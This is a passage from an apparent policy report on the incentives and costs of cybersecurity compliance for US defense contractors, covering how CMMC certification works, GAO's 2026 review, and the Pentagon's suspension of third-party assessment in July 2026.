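Contractors had to pay to secure their networks, but the Pentagon got most of the benefit. Under self-attestation, contractors that skipped the work usually kept their contracts. These incentives help explain the weaknesses auditors found, though confusion about the rules and a shortage of skilled staff also contributed.

### The government bore most of the loss

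When a thief copies missile drawings from a supplier's network, the supplier still has the drawings, so it can deliver the parts and send its invoice as before. The armed forces bear most of the damage, because they may later face an enemy who knows how the missile works. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm that falls on someone other than the party who could have prevented it, and they expect firms to spend too little on preventing such harms.

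At a March 2019 hearing, William LaPlante described a visit to the Dubai air show (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Cybersecurity Responsibilities of the Defense Industrial Base*, 2020). LaPlante had run acquisition for the Air Force and by then worked for MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the government. He said that China's J-31 fighter looked like the American F-35 except for its second engine, and that a Chinese brochure showed "a dead-on copy" of the MQ-9 drone. He conceded that the insides might differ.

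Nobody has a good figure for the total loss or for how it is split between contractors and the government. The Department of Defense (2020) cited an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, but that figure covers every industry.

Michael MacKay, chief technology officer of Progeny Systems, a defense firm with just under 500 employees, told the senators that his company's first breach could be its last. He said the company was not a large prime contractor that was "too big to fail and too big to punish". *Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Internet Security Alliance, a trade association, argues that ordinary business risk does not determine what the largest firms spend on security, because they sell to governments that have few alternatives.

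An attack can also stop a factory. Christopher Peters, a consultant who had visited more than 200 small and medium-sized manufacturers, mentioned a German steel mill where hackers kept a blast furnace from shutting down. But fear of lost production does not necessarily lead a manufacturer to protect drawings. Peters often found passwords taped to factory machines so that anyone could log in and fix a fault quickly.

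A rule proposed in 2025 for contractors across the federal government would shift some of the loss back to them. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Proposed Rule to Implement Controlled Unclassified Information Program*, a contractor at fault for an incident could have to pay for the government's response. Charging the contractor for the military value of a stolen design would be much harder.

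### Buyers could not see security

LaPlante told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he could measure a radar's cost, schedule and performance, but "I do not know how to measure cybersecurity." Even with a list of the requirements a firm has met, a buyer cannot tell how much less data the firm will lose by meeting them.

A buyer comparing two bids can see the prices more easily than the security, so a bidder that has paid for good security may just look expensive. Some manufacturers told Peters that they had spent heavily to comply, while competitors that had done nothing or had "simply lied about compliance" were still winning Pentagon work. He had promised his sources anonymity and named no companies, and firms that lose contracts have a motive to accuse their rivals. Still, the audits had found contracting offices that never checked compliance, so a company could have won work from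 them by lying.

Contractors did not expect to lose work over weak security. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, surveyed the industry in spring 2019 and published the results in *Beyond Obfuscation* (2019). Respondents ranked losing a contract over poor cybersecurity as the least likely of five events, behind an outside attack, a Pentagon audit, sabotage by a disgruntled employee, and a power failure or similar disruption. The group recruited respondents through its own emails and website, so they may have been more engaged with the subject than most contractors.

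Unless security helped a firm win contracts, the firm had little commercial reason to spend more on it than its rivals did. Industry had a valid concern about making security a factor in awards, however. John Luddy of the Aerospace Industries Association warned that companies would tell one another less about attacks if security became a competitive advantage.

### What the 110 requirements cost

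The most detailed official cost estimate is for contractors outside defense. The FAR Council, which writes purchasing rules for the whole federal government, estimated what they would spend to implement the same 110 requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Controlled Unclassified Information Rule Standardizes and Extends Cybersecurity Requirements* includes the figures.

| | Small firm | Larger firm |
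|---|---|---|
| Labor, first year | $148,200 (1,560 hours) | $543,400 (5,720 hours) |
| Hardware and software, first year | $27,500 | $140,000 |
| **Total, first year** | **$175,700** | **$683,400** |
| Labor, each later year | $98,800 (1,040 hours) | $494,000 (5,200 hours) |
| Hardware and software, each later year | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| **Total, each later year** | **$103,800** | **$574,000** |

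Labor makes up 84 percent of a small firm's cost in the first year and 95 percent in later years, when the work is about half of a full-time job.

Small firms often had nobody to do that job. LaPlante said that even MITRE, with about 1,000 cybersecurity experts, found the standard "an enormous challenge". In NDIA's survey, 94 percent of respondents at companies with more than 500 employees said they needed two proofs of identity to log on, compared with 62 percent at smaller ones. Small companies rated their readiness to comply with the DFARS clause at 54 out of 100 on average, and larger ones at 72.

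Manufacturers faced a further problem that the estimate does not include. Peters explained that factory machines often run on operating systems as old as Windows NT or DOS, which owners can't easily update. Adding antivirus software or a firewall may interrupt production. He also found that companies had underestimated the cost of security by up to a factor of ten, and that some small manufacturers had given up defense work because of the rules.

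### How much the Pentagon paid back

A contractor can recover some of this money from its customers, normally by treating security as overhead, a shared cost like rent that it spreads across its contracts. Most respondents to NDIA's survey said they included security in their prices this way, though they would have preferred to charge the Pentagon for it directly.

How much of their security costs contractors recover depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the Pentagon pays the contractor's allowable costs, including a share of overhead. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor recovers its security costs only if it can win with a price that includes them. The sum of $103,800 is about 0.5 percent of annual sales for a company that sells $20 million a year, but about 5 percent for one that sells $2 million, enough to lose a close competition to a rival that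 spends nothing on security.

Suppliers that do little defense work also have trouble recovering the cost of security. If a quarter of a company's sales are to the Pentagon and it spreads overhead evenly across its sales, its defense contracts cover only a quarter of its security costs. Commercial customers may refuse to pay the rest. In the survey, 52 percent of prime contractors earned more than 80 percent of their revenue from the Pentagon, compared with 23 percent of second-tier subcontractors. Few second-tier firms answered, so the second figure is rough.

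Small firms were also less likely to have an accounting system approved by government auditors, which a company normally needs for cost-reimbursement work. Forty percent of respondents had never estimated the cost of complying with the clause, so they were unlikely to have priced it accurately.

### Firms did not always know what to protect

The Pentagon often failed to label its own sensitive documents. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) examined 300 documents containing CUI from nine parts of the department. Of these, 139 (46 percent) lacked the required headers and footers, and 145 lacked the box that identifies who designated the information and why it needs protection.

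The sample was not statistical, and two units accounted for 76 of the 139 documents. In the other seven units, 29 percent of the documents lacked headers and footers. Some documents did carry a warning because staff had used old templates marked "For Official Use Only". The three contractors in the audit generally marked their documents properly.

Too much labeling is also a problem. Luddy told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the public registry listed over 100 categories of CUI, that the guide to marking it was 41 pages long, and that the definition covered nearly everything a major contractor used in its defense work. He wanted a narrower definition so that firms could concentrate on the most sensitive material. He represented the companies that paid for the protection, so he had an interest in a shorter list. But a supplier that can't distinguish a guidance system's design from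 a routine memo must either protect both at considerable expense or guess which one needs protection.

### Prime contractors passed the duty down

The Pentagon relied on prime contractors to enforce the clause among their suppliers, but many primes did not know who those suppliers were. LaPlante called their knowledge of their supply chains "surprisingly uneven". Peters said that 23 contractors made the main shaft for the Chinook helicopter, and that a prime contractor knew its immediate supplier but not the firms further down. Subcontractors kept their suppliers' names private because they feared that a customer would buy directly from those suppliers.

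Few prime contractors had evidence of their subcontractors' security. In NDIA's survey, 26 percent had a system security plan from their subcontractors, 25 percent had asked for one, and 44 percent had none. Another 5 percent had taken action against a subcontractor. NDIA treats the missing plans as violations, but the clause did not require prime contractors to collect them. Among subcontractors, 43 percent had learned of the requirement only by finding it in their contracts. Just 11 percent had a prime contractor that explained how to comply and answered questions.

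MacKay's company brought its development partners onto its own network to deal with the problem. It could not do that with every machine shop, and he admitted that a supplier could promise to protect a drawing and then secretly pass it to a cheaper firm. LaPlante said the Air Force held prime contractors responsible when a small supplier's part made a missile fail, and asked why cybersecurity should be different. One reason is that a bad part shows up in testing, but the copying of a drawing may never be discovered. Seven years after the hearing, George Mason University's *Our Government Contracting Industrial Base* (2026) still lists inadequate visibility into supply chains as a challenge for even the largest companies.

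### When compliance pays

A firm that compares costs alone will comply if

C < (p × F) + L + B

where, for each year:

- C is the cost of compliance.
- p is the chance that the government catches and penalizes a firm that does not comply.
- F is the penalty.
- L is the expected loss from breaches that compliance would prevent.
- B is the profit the firm can expect to lose if customers turn away because of its weak security.

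The economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime in 1968. In his model, deterrence depends on both the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it.

A hypothetical machine shop has 40 employees and almost none of the required safeguards. It sells $8 million of parts a year and makes a $400,000 profit on the half it sells for defense. By the FAR Council's figures for a small firm, compliance would cost $383,300 over three years, or about $128,000 a year.

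Suppose a serious breach would cost the shop $500,000 and compliance would cut the yearly chance of one from 5 to 3 percent. Compliance would then save the shop an expected $10,000 a year. If weak security also carries a 1 percent chance of losing a year's defense profit, avoiding that risk is worth another $4,000.

Known settlements have averaged about four a year since the start of 2025. If roughly 80,000 firms hold CUI, counting subcontractors, a firm's chance of settling in a given year is about one in 20,000. Swiss Automation, a small machining company, settled for $421,234. For a settlement of that size, the expected penalty is about $21 a year.

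| Yearly chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Total gain from complying | Worth $128,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (4 firms in 80,000) | $21 | $14,021 | No |
| 0.1% | $421 | $14,421 | No |
| 1% | $4,212 | $18,212 | No |
| 10% | $42,123 | $56,123 | No |
| One in three | $140,411 | $154,411 | Yes |

The shop would break even at a yearly chance of about 27 percent. If it could recover half its costs through higher prices, the break-even chance would fall to about 12 percent, which is still more than 2,000 times the actual rate of settlements.

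The shop's own interest in avoiding breaches would not bring it close to full compliance either. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, a firm should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected breach loss on security. This shop expects to lose $25,000 a year without the safeguards, so its limit is about $9,000 a year.

Outside assessment changes the result mainly because a shop that fails cannot win work for which the Pentagon requires a certificate. The assessor does not impose fines. For a shop with $400,000 of yearly profit at stake, compliance pays once assessments catch about three in ten of the firms that fall short, leaving aside the assessor's fee. A shop that earns only $100,000 a year from defense would not comply even if assessors caught every violation. It would do better to leave the market, as some of the manufacturers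 Peters met had done.

### How far to trust the calculation

The penalty is the least certain of these numbers because settlements have varied widely and a firm barred from government contracts could lose everything. But if the chance of a penalty is one in 20,000, the penalty would have to be about $2.3 billion before complying made financial sense for the shop.

The stated chance of a penalty is also too low for firms that break the rules, because it is averaged over every firm that holds CUI. If half of those firms comply, the chance for the rest doubles and their expected penalty rises to $42. Some firms also pay for lawyers during investigations that end without a settlement. But even if the true chance were 100 times the stated one, the expected penalty would be only about $2,100.

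Larger firms run a greater risk of a penalty because they are more likely to employ a potential whistleblower. Suppose that 2,000 of the 80,000 firms are large and account for three of the four settlements each year. At the recent average settlement of $4.5 million, a large firm's expected penalty would be $6,750 a year, while compliance costs about $610,000 a year.

A large firm's own breach losses matter much more than the risk of prosecution. NDIA cites a Ponemon Institute estimate that the average US breach costs $8.19 million. If compliance cut the firm's yearly chance of such a breach by five percentage points, it would save about $410,000 a year on average, or two-thirds of the cost of compliance. The Ponemon figure is an average across industries and may not fit a defense contractor. Still, breach losses and cost recovery are a better explanation than fear of prosecution for why large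 firms reported stronger security.

The decision rule also assumes that a firm knows the numbers, and many contractors did not. In an earlier survey that Peters cited, 60 percent of respondents had not read the DFARS documentation, and only 40 percent of those who had read NIST SP 800-171 found it clear. In the 2019 survey, 47 percent had attended no outside training on the clause. Respondents also ranked a Pentagon audit as the second most likely of the five events, although audits were rare. A firm that overestimates its chance of an audit and still does not prepare is not behaving as the rule predicts.

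However, confusion is hard to separate from incentives. A company that expected to lose its contracts for breaking a rule would probably have read the rule. In 2022, 156 contractors sharply lowered their scores after the government announced that it would begin checking them.

The Pentagon could also have made compliance cheaper for firms that were confused or short of staff. MacKay said that a two-day practice audit arranged by the Navy had been "eye-opening and invaluable" for his company. LaPlante favored a secure cloud service, sponsored by the Pentagon, that small contractors could use instead of building their own defenses. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, doubted that stricter requirements without such help would improve security much, and expected them to drive out innovative small businesses. Peters also wanted help for small manufacturers, but he asked for a measure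 of compliance that a customer, a government agency or an independent third party could certify.

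## How CMMC was built to replace trust with certification, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would have outsiders check contractors' security instead of taking their word for it. The program, CMMC, left most of the security requirements unchanged. For most firms that handled CUI, it was a way to check whether they met the 110 requirements they had already agreed to. The Pentagon took six years and two versions to put CMMC into its contracts, and the finished version still relied on contractors' own statements in several places.

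### From five levels to three

*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces CMMC to the Inspector General's 2019 audit and to a defense law for fiscal year 2020, in which Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. In the program's governing rule, the Pentagon says CMMC provides "a viable means of conducting the volume of assessments necessary" to verify contractors' security. The Pentagon turned to private firms because its own assessors could not do that many; they had planned about 310 assessments a year for tens of thousands of companies.

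In March 2020 the Defense Department signed an agreement with a new private organization, now called the Cyber AB, to accredit the outside firms that would assess contractors. The first version of CMMC, established that year, had five levels. Contractors objected to its complexity, the number of requirements and especially the cost of outside assessments. Many of the objections came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the industry. The first version also didn't allow contractors to submit a plan to fix a gap later. Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication, described that allowance as a new feature of the second version.

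Friedman (2024), in *CMMC program rule goes into effect marking significant milestone to launch official*, dates that second version, CMMC 2.0, to November 2021. It followed an internal review that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had ordered early in the Biden administration. The Pentagon cut the five levels to three, which it presented as a simplification for small and medium-sized businesses. It also let some of the firms that held CUI go back to assessing themselves, a practice the Inspector General's auditors would judge ineffective the following year.

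The Pentagon then needed two regulations. The program rule, published on 15 October 2024 and in force from 16 December, set out the levels, the procedures and the duties of assessors. Official assessments could then begin, but most contracts did not yet require them. A separate procurement rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 10 September, added CMMC to the Pentagon's purchasing rules from 10 November 2025, almost eight years after the deadline for implementing the 110 requirements.

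### What each level requires

| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | 110 | An accredited or authorized private firm, called a C3PAO | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI for the most critical programs | 110 plus 24 | The government's own assessors, DIBCAC, after a C3PAO | Every three years |

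Federal contract information is a broader and less sensitive category than CUI. It covers almost anything that a company receives or produces under a government contract and that the government does not intend to publish. The 15 requirements for protecting it are basic ones, such as limiting who can log on and escorting visitors. A company must meet all of them and cannot use a plan of action to postpone any.

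The official who runs a purchase chooses the level, based on factors such as the program's importance and the threat to the information. At Level 2, this choice also determines whether the contractor can assess itself. According to GAO, contractors must use a C3PAO if their CUI belongs to the defense categories in the National Archives registry. Those categories include controlled technical information, so contractors holding the kind of designs that thieves had been stealing would normally need an outside assessment.

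Level 3 is for systems that an enemy state might attack persistently and with large resources. Its 24 additional requirements include a round-the-clock security operations center, an incident response team that can deploy within 24 hours, and a yearly test in which specialists try to break in. A firm must hold a full Level 2 certificate for the same systems before DIBCAC will assess it. When a prime contractor needs Level 3, a subcontractor that handles CUI for the same contract needs only a Level 2 certificate, unless the Pentagon asks for more.

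### Four phases

The Pentagon planned to introduce these demands over three years. SecurityWeek's *CMMC Live* gives the start dates, and the program rule describes the planned requirements for each phase.

| Phase | Planned start | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Level 2 certification by a C3PAO for applicable new contracts |
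| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Level 2 certification to extend contracts awarded since the program began, and Level 3 for applicable new contracts |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | CMMC requirements in all applicable contracts, including extensions of older ones |

Very small purchases and purchases solely of off-the-shelf products were exempt. Phase 1 began on time, and buying offices could already ask for a C3PAO's certificate during that phase. Phase 2 would have made this the normal practice, but the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 in July 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

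From 2020 until Phase 1 of CMMC began, a contractor could report any score, even a negative one, and remain eligible for contracts. Phase 1 required a firm that assessed itself at Level 2 to reach a minimum score and have a senior official vouch for the result. But a company with a true score of 60 now had to improve its security, give up the contract or report a false number. The minimum therefore gave firms with weak security a stronger reason to exaggerate, a year before the Pentagon planned to have outsiders check most of them.

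### How a Level 2 certification works

A contractor begins by defining the scope of the assessment, meaning the equipment, people and services that the assessors will examine. It lists its equipment, describes it in the system security plan and draws a diagram of the network. How closely the assessors look then depends on what each item does:

- They check computers that store, process or transmit CUI against all 110 requirements.
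- They check firewalls and other security equipment against the requirements relevant to its function.
- For computers that could hold CUI but that company policy keeps free of it, they read the security plan. They can make a limited check if something raises doubts.
- For factory machines, test equipment and other devices that the company can't fully secure, they only read the plan.
- They do not assess equipment that the company has separated from CUI, though the company must be ready to justify leaving it out.

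CMMC also covers the outside services a contractor uses. A cloud provider that stores CUI for the contractor must meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or its equivalent. If another company manages the contractor's network and handles CUI in the process, the assessors examine its services as part of the contractor's assessment.

The contractor then hires a C3PAO, which sends a team of at least two certified assessors. The team leader needs five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The team works from NIST SP 800-171A, a companion guide that breaks the standard's 110 requirements into 320 objectives. Each objective is a statement that an assessor can find true or false.

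Assessors collect evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the equipment. These methods can produce different results. One research contractor in the Inspector General's 2022 audit had turned off its firewall's logs and alerts, which a test of the firewall would have revealed but a written policy on monitoring would not. Assessors cannot accept drafts or unapproved policies as evidence.

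A company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every applicable objective, so a company that fails one objective out of four fails the requirement. It can submit further evidence until ten business days after the active part of the assessment ends, provided the C3PAO has not yet delivered its report.

CMMC keeps the older scoring method's allowances for equipment that can never comply and for temporary deficiencies, but a company must show progress in fixing a deficiency.

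### The minimum score and the 180 days

CMMC scores firms using the Pentagon's existing weights of one, three and five points. A firm that meets all 110 requirements receives final status, and one that falls short can receive conditional status if it scores at least 88 of 110 points, or 80 percent. The law firm McDermott's *CMMC Level 2* described this minimum as new when the Pentagon proposed the program rule.

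Even with a high enough score, a firm can postpone only requirements worth one point each. The exception is encryption that works but lacks FIPS validation, which carries a three-point deduction. The firm can never postpone these six requirements: the system security plan, the control of connections to outside systems, the control of what the company posts publicly, and three concerning visitors and physical access.

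The hypothetical machine shop that gave itself a score of 92 clears the minimum but would still fail. It does not control USB drives or scan for software flaws, which are five-point gaps, and its incomplete multifactor authentication is a three-point gap. Fixing all three would raise its score to 105. It could then receive conditional status despite its unvalidated encryption, untested incident response plan and reuse of old passwords, if the assessors found nothing else. But the government assessor in the earlier example also found unreviewed logs, late software repairs and a missing inventory, and any one of these would block certification until the shop corrected it.

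A firm with conditional status could have as many as 22 one-point requirements unmet, a fifth of the standard. It can still win the contract, because the procurement rule in the Federal Register allows awards on conditional status. The firm has 180 days to close the gaps and have a C3PAO confirm the fixes. If it misses the deadline, its status expires and it can't win further contracts that require Level 2 certification. The Pentagon can also apply its ordinary breach-of-contract remedies to any contract already under way.

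This limit is much stricter than the Pentagon's position in 2017, when a contractor could call itself compliant no matter how many requirements were still on its plan of action. The limit also applies to firms that assess themselves, but those firms confirm their own repairs.

### What the Pentagon receives

A C3PAO uploads its finding on every objective to a Pentagon database, which passes the resulting status to the supplier database, SPRS. The Pentagon can therefore see which safeguards a certified company had or lacked. Contractors that assess themselves still report only their total score, the scope, and whether they used a plan of action.

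The evidence stays with the contractor, which must keep it for six years. To reveal any later tampering, the contractor computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and the C3PAO uploads the list of hashes. An investigator who doubted a certificate could ask for the files and use the hashes to confirm that they were the ones the contractor had prepared for the assessment.

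A certificate lasts three years. If a firm is first granted conditional status, the three years start on that date, so it gains no extra time by closing its gaps slowly.

After each assessment and every year afterwards, a senior official responsible for compliance must affirm in SPRS that the company has implemented the applicable requirements and will maintain them. The company must supply the official's name and title. Without a current affirmation, it is not eligible for new contracts at that CMMC level. DeLong, Goertz and Hontos (2025), in *CMMC Phase 1 Begins November 10, Raising Complex Compliance and Enforcement Risks*, warned contractors that these affirmations would expose them to new enforcement risks under the False Claims Act.

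Their warning is plausible, because an affirmation is a dated statement with a named author. The minimum score also weakens the defense that the Pentagon would have accepted a contractor's true score, since a score below 88 is too low for either kind of Level 2 status.

### Who checks the assessors

The Cyber AB authorizes and accredits C3PAOs, and the Pentagon's CMMC program office supervises the Cyber AB. Assessors can see where a contractor's network is weak, so each C3PAO must pass a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC. The C3PAO's assessment staff undergo background investigations, and the government reviews the firm for foreign ownership or influence. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB trained and certified individual assessors until December 2025, when the Cyber AB announced that the professional association ISACA would take over the role.

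A C3PAO can start work before it meets ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and has 27 months from authorization to meet it. A firm could therefore issue certificates, each valid for three years, before it is accredited under that standard.

The same firm can sell both CMMC preparation and certification. To limit conflicts of interest, the program rule also bars anyone who has helped a company prepare for an assessment from taking part in that company's certification for three years. Within each C3PAO, a certified assessor who was not on the assessment team must review the quality of its work. A contractor that disputes its result can appeal to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB.

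If the program office has reason to doubt a contractor's status, it can send government assessors from DIBCAC, whose findings replace the C3PAO's. The office can act on a report from the Cyber AB, an assessor or anyone else who knows the company's security practices. An employee who sees that a certificate is wrong can therefore report it to the office instead of filing a fraud suit, although the report pays no reward.

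### An assessor chosen and paid by the contractor

These safeguards do not remove the C3PAO's main conflict of interest. The contractor chooses the C3PAO, pays it and will need another assessment three years later. A C3PAO with a reputation for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB has a related problem. The Pentagon pays it nothing under their contract, and the program rule lists fees, licensing and memberships among the Cyber AB's possible sources of revenue, so it may depend on money from the industry it is supposed to discipline.

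C3PAOs do not seem to approve everyone. In CyberSheath's 2026 survey, more than a third of the contractors that had been through an outside assessment failed on the first attempt. But a survey of contractors cannot show how many of the companies that passed should have failed. To find out, DIBCAC would have to reassess a random sample of certified companies and compare the results, as it did with 16 self-assessments. The program rule lets the Pentagon order reassessments when it has doubts but sets no schedule for them.

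A harder problem is that the contractor controls the scope of the assessment. Many firms can reduce the number of computers that hold CUI by moving sensitive work onto a small separate network, which improves security and makes the assessment cheaper. But employees might not keep to that network. If an engineer emails a drawing through an ordinary commercial account, the drawing is now on a system that the C3PAO has not been told to examine. Penn State, MORSECORP and ILC all faced allegations about cloud services of this kind. If assessors suspect that CUI has reached computers meant to be free of it, they can make a limited check, but under the rule that check "shall not materially increase the assessment duration nor the assessment cost".

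Similarly, assessors could certify a plant at Level 2 without testing its factory machines, even if workers had taped passwords to them. They would assess those machines at Level 3.

A certificate also describes a company's security only at the time of the assessment. Multifactor authentication tends to stay in place once installed, but someone has to keep reviewing logs and fixing software flaws. A firm that knows when its assessors are coming can clear a backlog of fixes beforehand and let it build up again afterward. Where a requirement calls for something to be done "periodically", CMMC lets the company choose the interval, but it can't exceed a year.

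Even with a C3PAO's certificate, the Pentagon relies on the contractor's own yearly affirmation of compliance for the rest of the three years. The purchasing rules in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* treat a conditional status as current only if the contractor's compliance has not changed since the status date, but the contractor is normally the one who would know of a change. Still, a recent inspection gives the Pentagon better grounds for trusting the contractor's statement than an unchecked score did.

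### GAO's review of March 2026

GAO published its review of the program on 12 March 2026, four months after Phase 1 began. It compared the Pentagon's planning documents with seven elements of a comprehensive strategy, such as clear goals, resources and responsibilities. The Pentagon had addressed six elements but only partly addressed the seventh, which was to identify outside factors that could prevent the program from meeting its goals.

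GAO identified three such factors from its interviews with officials and industry:

- The private sector might not supply enough assessors. By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs, and there were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team.
- Small companies might leave defense work because of the cost of assessment and certification.
- The standard was changing. CMMC uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, but NIST had issued Revision 3 in May 2024. Updating the training and examinations after a change in the rules could take up to a year.

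Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not assessed these factors because the factors were outside the department's control, and that they had not known they needed to document them. They thought they could manage the risks with waivers. A January 2025 memorandum allowed senior acquisition officials to drop the CMMC assessment requirement from a purchase, for instance if the requirement would leave too few bidders.

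GAO replied that waivers did not address the shortage of assessors. The memorandum also advised against waivers for work that required contractors with security clearances, so their suppliers would need certificates even if no assessor was available. Frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of verifying security. They might also give a contractor accused of fraud evidence that the requirement was not material under the *Escobar* test.

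GAO made one recommendation, that the Pentagon's chief information officer assess and document the outside factors and develop ways of dealing with them.

The review also gives figures on the Pentagon's own preparations, though GAO made no recommendation about them. Acquisition staff choose the CMMC level for each purchase and check a bidder's status. The program office wanted 70 percent of the relevant staff to take new CMMC courses within a year of the program's start, or about 113,000 people for the introductory course alone. By September 2025, seven months after that course opened, 267 people had completed it. The courses were voluntary, and officials were still deciding whether to require them.

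Help for small contractors was uneven. A free Pentagon service offering advice and training had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025. A secure cloud service where small firms could do their defense work was still a pilot with 75 participants. William LaPlante had recommended something similar to the Senate in 2019.

GAO's score of six out of seven rates planning and is not evidence that certified companies lose less data. GAO also did not test the quality of C3PAOs' assessments. Its warning about outside factors is still useful, because the Pentagon had made a security program depend on a private market without working out what to do if that market was too small.

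The Pentagon accepted the recommendation and promised in its written response to examine the three factors GAO had named. It said it would also assess how effectively the CMMC requirements reduced risk and whether they fitted the National Defense Strategy and the Secretary's priorities. This put the requirements themselves under review, whereas GAO had taken them as given and asked how the Pentagon would carry them out.

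## The Pentagon suspends third-party certification, July to December 2026

On 13 July 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which would have required a certificate from an outside assessor for applicable new contracts from 10 November. Contractors continued to assess themselves, and Davies gave no date for a restart.

### The July memoranda and the September order

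Davies signed her memorandum in front of reporters, beside Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). She placed every pending and future CMMC milestone "in abeyance until further notice", as quoted in the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The suspension therefore also covered the later phases, including the government's own Level 3 assessments.

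Duffey issued a memorandum the same day with instructions for contracting officers:

- They were to amend open solicitations as soon as possible to remove any demand for a C3PAO certificate or a Level 3 assessment.
- They were to take the same terms out of existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change.
- They could not grant waivers during the review.

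Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) warned in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that a contractor whose contract already required a certificate still had to get one until the contracting officer changed the terms. They also thought that a buying office could still ask for a C3PAO certificate at its discretion, as the Phase 1 rules allowed. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026), however, describes Duffey's memorandum as ruling out any new C3PAO or Level 3 requirement.

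On 3 September the Pentagon made the instructions binding. John Tenaglia, head of its pricing and contracting office, issued a class deviation, an order that lets contracting officers depart from the standard purchasing rules for a group of contracts. The order required officers to remove third-party assessments from solicitations and contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. In 2019 the same office had accepted the Inspector General's recommendation that officials assess contractors before and during a contract.

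Observers disagreed about what was left of the program. Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026) described it as "essentially ended". In *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods expected reform. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, called the suspension "another momentary pause" and pointed out that any company could still buy a certification assessment.

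### What contractors still had to do

Davies and Duffey did not change the security requirements. Contractors still had to implement the 110 requirements, keep a security plan, report incidents within 72 hours, post their scores and have a senior official affirm compliance every year. Phase 1 also stayed in force, so a firm that assessed itself at Level 2 still needed a score of at least 88. A firm below that minimum had the same reason as before to exaggerate its score, but there was no longer a date after which an outsider would probably check it.

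The Pentagon had already made the older self-assessment part of CMMC. On 1 February 2026 it dropped provision 252.204-7019, which had required a score since 2020, because the CMMC clause made it redundant. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronology from a company that sells compliance software, records the change. The companion clause that gives government assessors access to contractors remains under a new number but now covers only medium and high assessments.

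With certification suspended, those government assessments were the only outside check the Pentagon itself still required. It promised "select" assessments and named a practical benchmark, its "Brilliant at the Basics" list of ten basic practices for office and factory systems. Contractors still had to meet all 110 requirements, but the Pentagon had too few assessors of its own to visit most firms.

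Government assessors can find serious problems when they do visit. In June 2026 LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had not met the security terms of two Navy contracts. DIBCAC's assessors had scored the company at −170. The Justice Department named no whistleblower, so this case, unlike most of the earlier ones, may not have begun with an insider's lawsuit.

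### What the cost estimates include

Davies's main argument was cost. The Pentagon cited estimates by the Small Business Administration (SBA) of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that is allowed to assess itself.

Both numbers include costs other than the assessment. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* separates three costs for a small contractor: the assessment, preparing evidence for it, and fixing gaps. A firm that assesses itself pays no C3PAO, so the $388,600 must consist of other costs. The FAR Council's figures imply that a small firm would spend a similar amount, $383,300, to implement the 110 requirements over three years, the life of one certificate. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the lower SBA estimate is mostly the cost of implementing security requirements.

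| Estimate | Amount | What it appears to cover | Does the suspension remove the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, outside assessor | $593,800 | Security work, evidence and assessment | Only in part |
| SBA, self-assessment | $388,600 | Mostly security work | No |
| Difference between the two | $205,200 | The added cost of an outside check | Yes |
| Pentagon, per C3PAO assessment | About $105,000 | The assessment, without the security work | Yes |
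| FAR Council, small firm over three years | $383,300 | Labor, hardware and software for the 110 requirements | No |

The added cost of an outside check is 35 percent of the SBA's total, or 22 percent of $488,300 using the Pentagon's figure for the assessment and the FAR Council's for the security work. So between 65 and 78 percent of the cost pays for security that contractors had agreed to provide by the end of 2017. The Pentagon's suspension saved them the rest, minus the cost of a careful self-assessment.

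These percentages apply to a firm that intends to comply whether or not it needs a certificate. A firm that had signed the DFARS clause but done little to comply would have faced nearly the whole bill once it needed one. Its owner could fairly say that certification would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though most of the money would go toward work the firm had already promised to do.

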